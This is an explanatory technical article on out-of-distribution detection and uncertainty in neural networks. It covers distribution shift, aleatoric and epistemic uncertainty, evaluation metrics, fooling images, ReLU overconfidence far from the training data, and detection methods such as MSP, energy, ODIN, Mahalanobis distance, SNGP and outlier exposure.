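# Out-of-distribution uncertainty in neural networks, and what optimisation does to it

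## What is an out-of-distribution input, and what should uncertainty say about it?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them so that the function's outputs match known answers on a collection of examples. The trained network returns an output for any input in the right format. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs will, given a photograph of an aeroplane, return probabilities for "cat" and "dog" that add up to 1, because those are its only two possible answers.

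Most models are built on the assumption that the inputs they receive in use come from the same distribution as their training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Since 2017, a large literature has looked for ways to make a network signal when the assumption fails, so that a driving system, for instance, can hand control back to a person. Related work tries to attach a reliable measure of uncertainty to every prediction. Both mostly study naturally occurring inputs. Many networks now also receive inputs that a search or training procedure has picked because the network scores them highly, and an uncertainty signal that detects naturally occurring out-of-distribution inputs may or may not work on these.

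### Training distributions and the ways they shift

Each training example is a pair of an input X and a label Y, drawn from a probability distribution P(X, Y) called the training distribution. Nobody can write down a formula for this distribution when the inputs are photographs.

Covariate shift changes how the inputs look and leaves the labels alone: P(X) differs between training and use, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the case of a classifier that has learned from pictures of dogs on grass and then meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. It is still a dog. Semantic shift brings in new classes. In the formal version of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the classes in the test data and the classes in the training data have no member in common. The aeroplane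 is a semantic shift for the cat-dog classifier, and so is a fox. (Usage varies: Tamang and colleagues count any change in P(Y|X) as semantic shift, which would also cover an old class that acquires a new meaning.)

Strictly speaking, a distribution describes a source of inputs, not a single input. An ordinary photograph of a dog could come from the training source or a new one, and no detector could tell which. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data in earlier work, so they proposed one that rules out such overlap in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of some forty detection methods. A new distribution counts as OOD if, for any share of its probability below 100%, some region of input space contains at least that share and essentially none of the training distribution's probability. If the training distribution is photographs of cats and dogs,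 photographs of aeroplanes meet this definition, but slightly blurred photographs of dogs may not.

Benchmarks usually narrow the task further, to detecting semantic shift only. They count the dog in the raincoat as in-distribution because, according to *COOkeD* (2025), the classifier should be able to label it. But *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading detectors of the time relied heavily on covariate shift, though they were meant to find new classes, and that their performance dropped once the test included familiar classes with a changed appearance.

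Researchers also separate near OOD from far OOD. *COOkeD* defines near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD data as differing in general appearance as well. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox photographed in a garden is near and a scanned handwritten digit is far. The aeroplane photograph is in between, because it is also a photograph but shows nothing with fur, legs or eyes. When the training data were small photographs of objects in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by content, counting other object photographs as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. Content didn't separate the test sets clearly for the thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard large image collection, so they sorted those by how well existing detectors did on them, which means that "far" on ImageNet partly means "easy to detect".

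### Unfamiliar, ambiguous, wrong

Someone who wants a network to be "uncertain" about the aeroplane may be asking whether the input comes from another distribution, whether its label is ambiguous, or whether the prediction is wrong.

Whether an input is unfamiliar, whether its label is ambiguous and whether the network's prediction is wrong are separate questions. A photograph of a cat and a dog asleep in one basket may well belong to the training distribution, but its label is ambiguous. A photograph of a dog in a raincoat is unfamiliar but unambiguous, and the network may classify it correctly. If the network assigns a 0.95 probability of "dog" to a badly lit cat, its prediction is wrong even though the input is familiar and unambiguous. A photograph of an aeroplane is unfamiliar, and both available answers, "cat" and "dog", are wrong, yet no person would find the picture ambiguous.

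A two-class output cannot distinguish these cases. If the network returns 0.5 and 0.5 for the aeroplane, which many people would regard as the right response, it gives the same output as it would for the cat and dog in the basket. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish label uncertainty (which of the known labels is right) from OOD uncertainty (whether the input belongs to the known classes at all). They found that image classifiers were markedly more uncertain about ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply, even though all of these photographs were in-distribution. They argue more broadly that detectors built on classifiers measure something other than OOD status.

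All three questions also apply to networks that predict a number, such as how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein. Noise in the laboratory measurement replaces the ambiguous label, and the size of the error replaces right and wrong. Which question matters depends on the use. Someone curating a dataset may want to find every unfamiliar image, while someone about to act on a prediction mostly wants to know whether it is wrong, and cares about unfamiliarity as a warning of that.

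### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The usual terms for uncertainty make a different distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

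The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model observes. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the roll of a fair die, the textbook example of pure chance, becomes deterministic for anyone who could measure all the relevant physical quantities, leaving no aleatoric uncertainty. Likewise, if a photograph is cropped to a patch of brown fur, the label is uncertain until the model sees a wider shot of the same animal. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

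To compute the two parts one needs several models that all fit the training data, for example networks trained from different random starting points. For a given input, model number m outputs a probability distribution p_m over the labels. The spread of a distribution has a standard measure, entropy, the sum over labels of −p log₂ p. It is 0 bits when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when two labels have half each. For M models with equal weight the decomposition reads

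$$H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + I$$

The left side, the entropy of the average prediction, is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions represents the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, represents the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which model is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives this form for a finite set of models, using plain averages. The mutual information also equals the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) from the average prediction to the individual ones, so it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the models make the same prediction.

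The averaged prediction alone does not show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose two models both output (0.5, 0.5) for a photograph. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the formula gives 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If one model instead outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each model's own entropy is only about 0.47 bits, which leaves about 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

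The decomposition depends on the set of models used, because the epistemic part is low whenever the models agree, even if nothing in their training justifies the agreement. If both networks output (0.5, 0.5) for the aeroplane, the formula counts the whole bit as aleatoric, although neither network was trained on aeroplanes. If both output (0.9, 0.1) because the wings happen to resemble whatever the networks use to recognise cats, the total falls to 0.47 bits and the epistemic part is still 0.

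Researchers also dispute whether mutual information is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply uncertainty measures to language-model agents, considers a learner who has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, each certain and each contradicting the other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum, one bit, if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it means the number of explanations still possible, since only two remain. Mutual information also seems odd at the opposite extreme, where a learner knows nothing and every probability of "cat" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The average entropy over that range is about 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits, well below the 0.53 bits for the two models that merely lean in opposite directions. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification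 with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this failure to peak under complete ignorance among the measure's known defects.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises an objection that bears more directly on OOD inputs. The most-cited definition describes epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data would remove. Young constructs a case with two places, A and B. All training examples come from A, where the label is a coin flip. At B, a hidden bit determines the label. The label at B stays uncertain by one full bit however many examples are collected at A, and the formula counts that whole bit as epistemic. A single labelled example from B removes it. So the definition holds only if the data come from the right place. An OOD input is typically like one from B. Another million photographs of cats and dogs, for example, may contain no information about aeroplanes.

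The network should have high epistemic uncertainty about the aeroplane and high aleatoric uncertainty about the basket. It should label the dog in the raincoat correctly and confidently if it has learned what makes something a dog, and have high epistemic uncertainty if it has not. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on cats and dogs, but does not directly reward any of these responses.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

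An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Sign conventions vary between papers, but here a higher score means the input is judged more likely to be OOD. The simplest score for a classifier is 1 minus its highest class probability, so a photograph to which the network gives 0.97 for "dog" scores 0.03. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs, such as photographs of aeroplanes, but also sends more ordinary dog photographs to a human.

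Researchers use the AUROC to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves, and it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three pet photographs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two aeroplanes score 0.3 and 0.9. The aeroplane has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. When Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet in 2023, the simple score above reached 0.76 on near-OOD images and 0.85 on far-OOD ones. The best method in their main comparison reached 0.96 on the far group but only 0.78 on the near group.

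The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95, measures a detector at a single threshold, but papers define it in two opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs, and report the share of ordinary inputs that it also flags. Li and colleagues set it so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, and report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Lower is better under both definitions, but results under one can't be compared directly with results under the other.

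When OOD inputs are rare, even a detector with good error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows something other than a cat or a dog, and a detector catches 95% of those with a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 photographs, it will flag 95 of the 100 OOD ones and 4,995 of cats and dogs, so about 98% of its alarms will be false.

AUROC and FPR@95 measure how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs, while calibration concerns error. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its success rate, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. If a network makes 60 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 48 right, the gap in that bin is 0.1; if it makes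 40 more at 0.6 and gets 24 right, the gap is 0, and the ECE is 0.06. The result depends on how the bins are drawn. A classifier that answers 0.5 for every photograph in an even mix of cats and dogs also has an ECE of 0, even though it can't tell them apart. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, avoids this second flaw because it also rewards probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when they are right. If the user can decline to act on a prediction, a risk–coverage curve is a more direct measure, since it shows the error rate among the most confident half of the predictions, the most confident tenth, and so on.

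Good calibration on familiar data is only weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar data, so Gillis and Trappenberg recommend testing on deliberately shifted data. Conformal prediction has the same limit. It outputs a set of labels that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, but the guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the old ones.

### Optimisation against a network's own outputs

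Every measure above uses test inputs, such as a folder of aeroplane images, that were chosen without using the detector's score. An AUROC of 0.96 is an average over such inputs, so it doesn't measure how well the detector would do on the one input in a billion that a search has picked out.

A network is optimised against its own outputs when a procedure changes its inputs, a plan or a model's parameters to raise the network's output. The output then serves as a proxy, a computed score that stands in for the true objective. In design optimisation, a search keeps the candidate molecules or proteins for which a network predicts the best laboratory results. In planning inside a learned model of the world, an algorithm uses a network to predict the consequences of different action sequences, then carries out the sequence with the best predicted outcome. In training on a learned reward, a language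 model shifts towards the answers that score highest with a reward model, a second network fitted to human preferences. In training on a model's own confidence, the model is rewarded for answers to which it already assigns high probability, with no outside check on whether they are true.

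## Why are neural networks confident far from their training data?

Classifiers can be nearly certain about meaningless inputs. In an early demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an evolutionary search, hoping to produce recognisable pictures of the classes in an image classifier's training data. Most of the results look like static or abstract patterns to people, yet the classifier assigned many of them to a class such as "starfish" or "baseball" with a probability above 99%.

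Their evolutionary algorithm scored images by the probability the network assigned to each class, and kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each one. At each step it made random changes to one of these images. If the altered image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced that class's image. In one version of the search, each pixel was a separate number, initially random. In the other, a formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns.

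Fewer than 50 generations of evolution were enough to find unrecognisable images that a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, classified as each digit with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool with images evolved pixel by pixel. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the thousand classes was only 22%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. When the images were evolved using formulas instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels in the direction that raises the class probability, also produced mostly unrecognisable images at 99.99% confidence.

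Many of the patterns contained some feature of their class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such features are enough for a classifier, because it learns what distinguishes the classes rather than what a whole starfish looks like. The region of input space it assigns to a class can therefore be much larger than the region the training photographs occupy.

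They also tried two defences. Adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class did not help the digit network, even after fifteen rounds of searching and retraining. It did help on ImageNet, where the median confidence reached by a new search fell from 88% to 12%. Averaging three networks with different architectures was less effective: within 4,000 generations, the search found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the thousand classes. All these figures come from deliberate searches, and a network may respond very differently to a meaningless image picked at random.

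### Why confidence grows along a ray

High confidence can also arise without a search if the input is far enough from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

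For any given input, some of the ReLUs are active and the rest output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its logits are an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant), f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row for each class. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and there are finitely many such regions, so a ReLU network is piecewise affine.

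Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it along a ray from the origin. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the same V and a apply however large α becomes. Let k be the class whose row gives the largest product with x. Its lead over another class l is

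$$f_k(\alpha x)-f_l(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k-v_l)\cdot x+(a_k-a_l)$$

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second is constant, so the lead over every other class eventually grows without limit. The confidence in class k is 1/(1 + Σ e^(−lead)), where the sum is over the other classes. As the leads grow, the sum goes to 0 and the confidence goes to 1.

Suppose that a network has two classes, "dog" and "cat", that an input lies in the last region of its ray, that the constants cancel, and that the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "cat" by 0.5. The confidence in "dog" is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.62. Multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 0.993, even though it adds no evidence for "dog" and moves the input further from every training example.

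The theorem requires that V have no two identical rows in any region. If the rows for "cat" and "dog" were identical, the gap between the two classes' scores would stay constant along the ray, and the confidence might never approach 1. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. The result holds for "almost any" direction rather than all, because two classes can tie exactly along a few exceptional ones.

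A common calibration method divides all logits by a constant called the temperature, but this does not remove the problem. At a temperature of 10, the gap of 5 shrinks back to 0.5, but scaling the input by another factor of ten restores it. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each unit responds to inputs near one training example and its response fades with distance, so all the logits approach zero far from the data and the classes become equally probable.

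### Bounded inputs and natural shifts

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a photograph multiplied by ten is usually no longer a valid image. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, and it does not explain the fooling images, which all stayed within the valid range. Most practical failures on photographs involve inputs at an ordinary distance that share features with a known class, such as a fox, which shares fur and a muzzle with a dog.

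The growth in confidence along rays can still matter within the valid range of pixel values. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of colour images. After they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of the images.

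Some inputs, such as time, have no natural upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to inputs in which only some coordinates grow. A network that predicts a disease score from a brain scan and a date can become arbitrarily confident as the date moves further into the future, even though the scan stays the same. The proof treats the fixed coordinates as part of the constants in the first layer.

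Many current networks use smoother units than ReLUs, such as the GELU, which is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small GELU networks to x² between −3 and 3, and 14 of 15 grew without bound on both sides. A good fit to x² needs some units that grow as x increases and others that grow as x decreases, and each group dominates the output on the side where it grows. These networks predict a number rather than a class, so the same straight-line growth appears as error. At x = 200, one network returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

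Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, prevents unlimited growth by rescaling the activations within a layer to a fixed spread, which keeps everything computed after it bounded. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, in infinitely wide networks, a single such step keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Small networks behaved the same way in their experiments. But a bounded logit gap can still be large, and a two-class network with a gap of 10 is 99.995% confident.

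There is also evidence that predictions often become less confident on ordinary unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise or drawings in place of photographs. As the shift grew, the predictions moved closer to the best constant answer, which is the one that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, so a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs would drift towards a probability of 0.5 for each.

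Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's internal features. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions. Features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions and shrink from layer to layer, until the network's constant terms dominate the output. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns inputs scaled up without limit, because blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch changes it in a different way. The drift did not appear for some inputs, including adversarial ones, which are deliberately altered to produce a wrong prediction.

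### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary digit classifier on noise images. Its average confidence on the noise was 0.46, and its confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.998. They then searched for changes to the noise, of up to 0.3 per pixel, that maximised the classifier's confidence. Average confidence rose to 1.00 and the AUROC fell to 0.03, which means that the classifier was almost always more confident on the altered noise than on real digits.

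As a remedy, they added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. In their stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), they searched within 0.3 per pixel of each noise image for the image on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to be unconfident there. The training search took 40 steps and the testing search took 200. The table gives the AUROCs for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

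| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered by a search | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs altered by a search | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |

Training on noise alone fixed the network's overconfidence on noise but left it as vulnerable to a search as before. ACET withstood the search around noise images without losing accuracy. Its error rate on ordinary photographs was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for normal training. It made no difference for the CIFAR-100 photographs, which were the unfamiliar images in the table most similar to the training data, and it raised detection of photographs altered by a search only to chance.

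ACET doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the data, because the network still uses ReLUs and the theorem still applies. ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8 to 45 on CIFAR-10 but did not change it on CIFAR-100. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, point out that no method of this type can guarantee low confidence far from the data. Their classifier includes a model of how probable the input is, and its class probabilities provably become almost uniform far from the data. Bayesian treatments of the last layer also bound confidence there.

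### An extra class that dominates far away

A network can also have an extra output for "none of the known classes", trained on unrelated images. An ordinary extra class gives no protection far from the training data, because it only adds one more row to V. Some class will win along each ray, but the theorem does not determine which. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) changed the formula for the extra logit so that the added class must win far from the data. The known classes keep logits that are weighted sums of the features in the last hidden layer, while the extra class uses the squares of those features, with weights that must all be positive.

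As features grow, their squares eventually outgrow any weighted sum of them. For example, a network with a single feature g might have a logit of 2g for "dog", 0 for "cat" and 0.1g² for the extra class. When g is 5, the logit for "dog" is 10 and the extra class's is 2.5, so the network answers "dog" with near certainty. The two logits are equal when g is 20, and when g is 100 the extra class has 1,000 and "dog" has 200. Rashid and colleagues prove that no known class can approach a probability of 1 along any ray, whatever network computes the features. For ReLU networks they also prove, under a condition like the one in the original theorem, that the extra class eventually becomes the most probable class along almost every ray.

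They tested this on random noise multiplied by 10,000, setting the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed. Normally trained networks let through more than 99% of the noise on all five datasets, and the new method let through none. Networks with an ordinary extra class let through between 0% and 100%, depending on the dataset and how the noise was scaled.

The squared logit made little difference on realistic images. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, 51% of unfamiliar images went undetected under normal training, compared with 6.0% when the extra class had a squared logit and 5.7% when it had an ordinary one. The improvement therefore seems to come from the 300,000 unrelated images that both extra classes trained on, and not from the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't prevent a search from finding inputs at ordinary distances that get confident but wrong predictions. In the example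 with one feature, any input that brings g to about 5 gets a confident "dog", whether or not it shows a dog. Rashid and colleagues leave training on adversarial inputs to future work.

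## Can one network's outputs or features reveal an unfamiliar input?

Most OOD detectors compute a score from the outputs or features of a trained classifier, without changing its parameters. The outputs are the logits and softmax probabilities, and the features are the activations of the last hidden layer.

### Scores from the outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, 1 minus the highest class probability, as a baseline in 2016. Its usual name is maximum softmax probability (MSP). For a classifier with C classes and logits f₁ to f_C it reads

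$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP discards their overall size. Logits of 10 for "dog" and 9 for "cat" give a probability of 0.73 for "dog", and so do logits of 2 and 1. If familiar photographs tend to produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones, that size is useful evidence. The maximum-logit score keeps it by using −max f_k. So does the energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020:

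$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}$$

For the two photographs above, the maximum-logit scores are −10 and −2 and the energy scores are −10.3 and −2.3, so the second photograph is more suspicious by both measures. The energy score is close to the maximum-logit score when one class leads clearly, but it can give odd results when no class leads. A thousand logits of 2 each give an energy of −8.9, while a single logit of 8 with all the others far below zero gives −8.0, so the input with no preferred class counts as more familiar.

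ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2017, changes MSP in two ways. It first divides the logits by a temperature T, often as large as 1,000. At such temperatures the highest probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(1+\frac{f_{\max}-\bar f}{T}\right)$$

where f̄ is the average logit. The ranking of inputs then depends on how far the top logit stands above the average, whereas in the ordinary softmax the closest rival matters most. (With only two classes, the temperature changes no ranking.) ODIN then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the highest probability, and scores the altered image. The probability tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Someone has to choose T and ε, and as Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out, the original method chose them with the help of OOD samples.

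### Distances between features

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to measure how far an input's features φ(x) lie from those of the training data. They computed the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

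Suppose a network that classifies cats and dogs has only two features. Dogs average (0, 0) and cats average (10, 0). Within each class, the variance is 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second, and the features are uncorrelated. Input A has features (3, 0) and input B has features (0, 2), so both are closest to the dog average. A is further from it in ordinary distance, at 3 compared with 2 for B. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 3²/4 = 2.25 for A and 2²/0.25 = 16 for B. This score rates B as more unfamiliar because cats and dogs vary much less along the second feature than along the first.

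The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2021 to improve the detection of near-OOD inputs, subtracts the distance to a single bell-shaped distribution fitted to all the training features, regardless of class. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, this distribution is centred at (5, 0), with variances of 29 and 0.25. The squared distance from it is 2²/29 = 0.14 for A and 5²/29 + 16 = 16.86 for B. The relative scores are therefore 2.11 for A and −0.86 for B, which reverses their order. An average dog at (0, 0) also scores −0.86, so the score no longer distinguishes B from an average dog. This happens because the subtraction cancels any deviation in a direction in which the classes do not differ. That helps if B is a dog with an odd collar but is a mistake if B is an aeroplane, and we cannot tell which it is from the training data.

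Sun and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption that each class forms one compact cloud. They scaled every feature vector to length 1 and used the distance to the k-th nearest training example as the score. If the dogs formed two clusters, such as sitting and running, their average could fall in the empty gap between them. An input at that average would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero but would be far from its nearest neighbours. This method requires storing the training features.

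Those features can come from a network other than the classifier. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) accepted a classifier's prediction only if enough training images lay within a fixed distance of the input, measured in a separate network's features. They rated the resulting gain in accuracy from 0 (no gain) to 1 (the largest possible gain). For one image classifier, the rating was 0.45 with features from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and 0.19 with features from MobileNet-V2, a small network trained on ImageNet labels.

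Neither family of scores is always better. The table shows AUROCs from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) for ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The three test sets are the far-OOD sets in OpenOOD, a benchmark collection by Zhang and colleagues.

| Score | iNaturalist (plants) | Textures | OpenImage-O (mixed objects) | Average |
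|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.912 | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.895 |
| Energy | 0.906 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.693 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.864 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance is the best of the five on textures and by far the worst on the other two sets. Performance also depends heavily on the network. Müller and Hein (2025) found that rescaling each feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance helps considerably. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues compared 21 detectors on eight newer and older classifiers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), and this rescaled distance or its relative version did best on six of the eight.

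### Feature collapse and distance-preserving training

A distance can reveal an aeroplane only if the network gives aeroplanes different features from cats and dogs. Researchers call it feature collapse when a network maps different inputs to the same features. No score computed from those features can separate the inputs. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent collapse, because it rewards only features that help tell the known classes apart.

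Collapse can hide even very large differences. According to *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), classifiers trained on medical images have an FPR@95 of 53% when the unfamiliar inputs are handwritten digits. The paper's explanation is that every training image is a scan, so recognising an image as a scan does not help with the diagnosis, and training does not encourage the network to represent that information. The paper proves that the information vanishes completely under an idealised form of training that keeps only what predicts the label, although real networks keep some of it.

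Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, trained 160 classifiers on fetal ultrasound images from one source, using eight uncertainty methods and four tasks. Each classifier learned to identify either the anatomical plane in the image, the scanner that produced it, the image type or the mother's weight group. Networks trained to recognise scanners were best at detecting images from other sites and cheaper equipment, with almost every uncertainty method. Training on anatomy was by far the best for detecting unfamiliar anatomical views from the original source.

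One remedy is to train the network so that different inputs keep different features. Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ (van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2020), learns one centre per class in feature space and uses the distance to the nearest centre as its uncertainty estimate. During training, it adds a gradient penalty that keeps the output sensitive to changes in the input.

SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (Liu and colleagues, 2020), builds the constraint into the layers. It uses residual blocks, which add a learned change g(h) to their input h. Spectral normalisation limits the size of the weights so that g can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most α, where α is less than 1. The triangle inequality then gives

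$$(1-\alpha)\,\|h-h'\|\;\le\;\|(h+g(h))-(h'+g(h'))\|\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\|h-h'\|$$

Two different inputs therefore cannot end up at the same point. SNGP replaces the usual last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. This also avoids the extreme confidence that ReLU classifiers reach far from the data.

The guarantee weakens with depth. If α is 0.5, one block preserves at least half of any distance, but ten blocks in a row are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth of it. The guarantee also applies to distances between inputs, and for images, the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how much their content differs. Shifting a photograph of a dog slightly to the left can change the pixels more than replacing the dog with a fox in the same pose. Engineers design image classifiers to ignore such shifts,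 and Li and colleagues note that this aim conflicts with using the same classifier to detect changes in appearance.

### Training on examples of OOD data

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, gives the network OOD examples during training. The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\;\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\;\mathbb E_{x'\sim \text{out}}\;\ell\big(f(x'),u\big)$$

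Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, u assigns the same probability to every class, and α sets the weight of the second part. The first part trains the network to label ordinary images correctly, and the second trains it to spread its probability evenly across the classes on outliers. Hein and colleagues trained on noise in the same way, but outlier exposure uses real photographs.

The method works best on inputs that resemble the chosen outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used photographs of 597 other classes as outliers. Detection improved on most test sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. The network's accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance was also more than ten percentage points lower than with ordinary training, presumably because it had learned to give uncertain predictions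 for anything unusual.

An explicit "other" class has a similar weakness. In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

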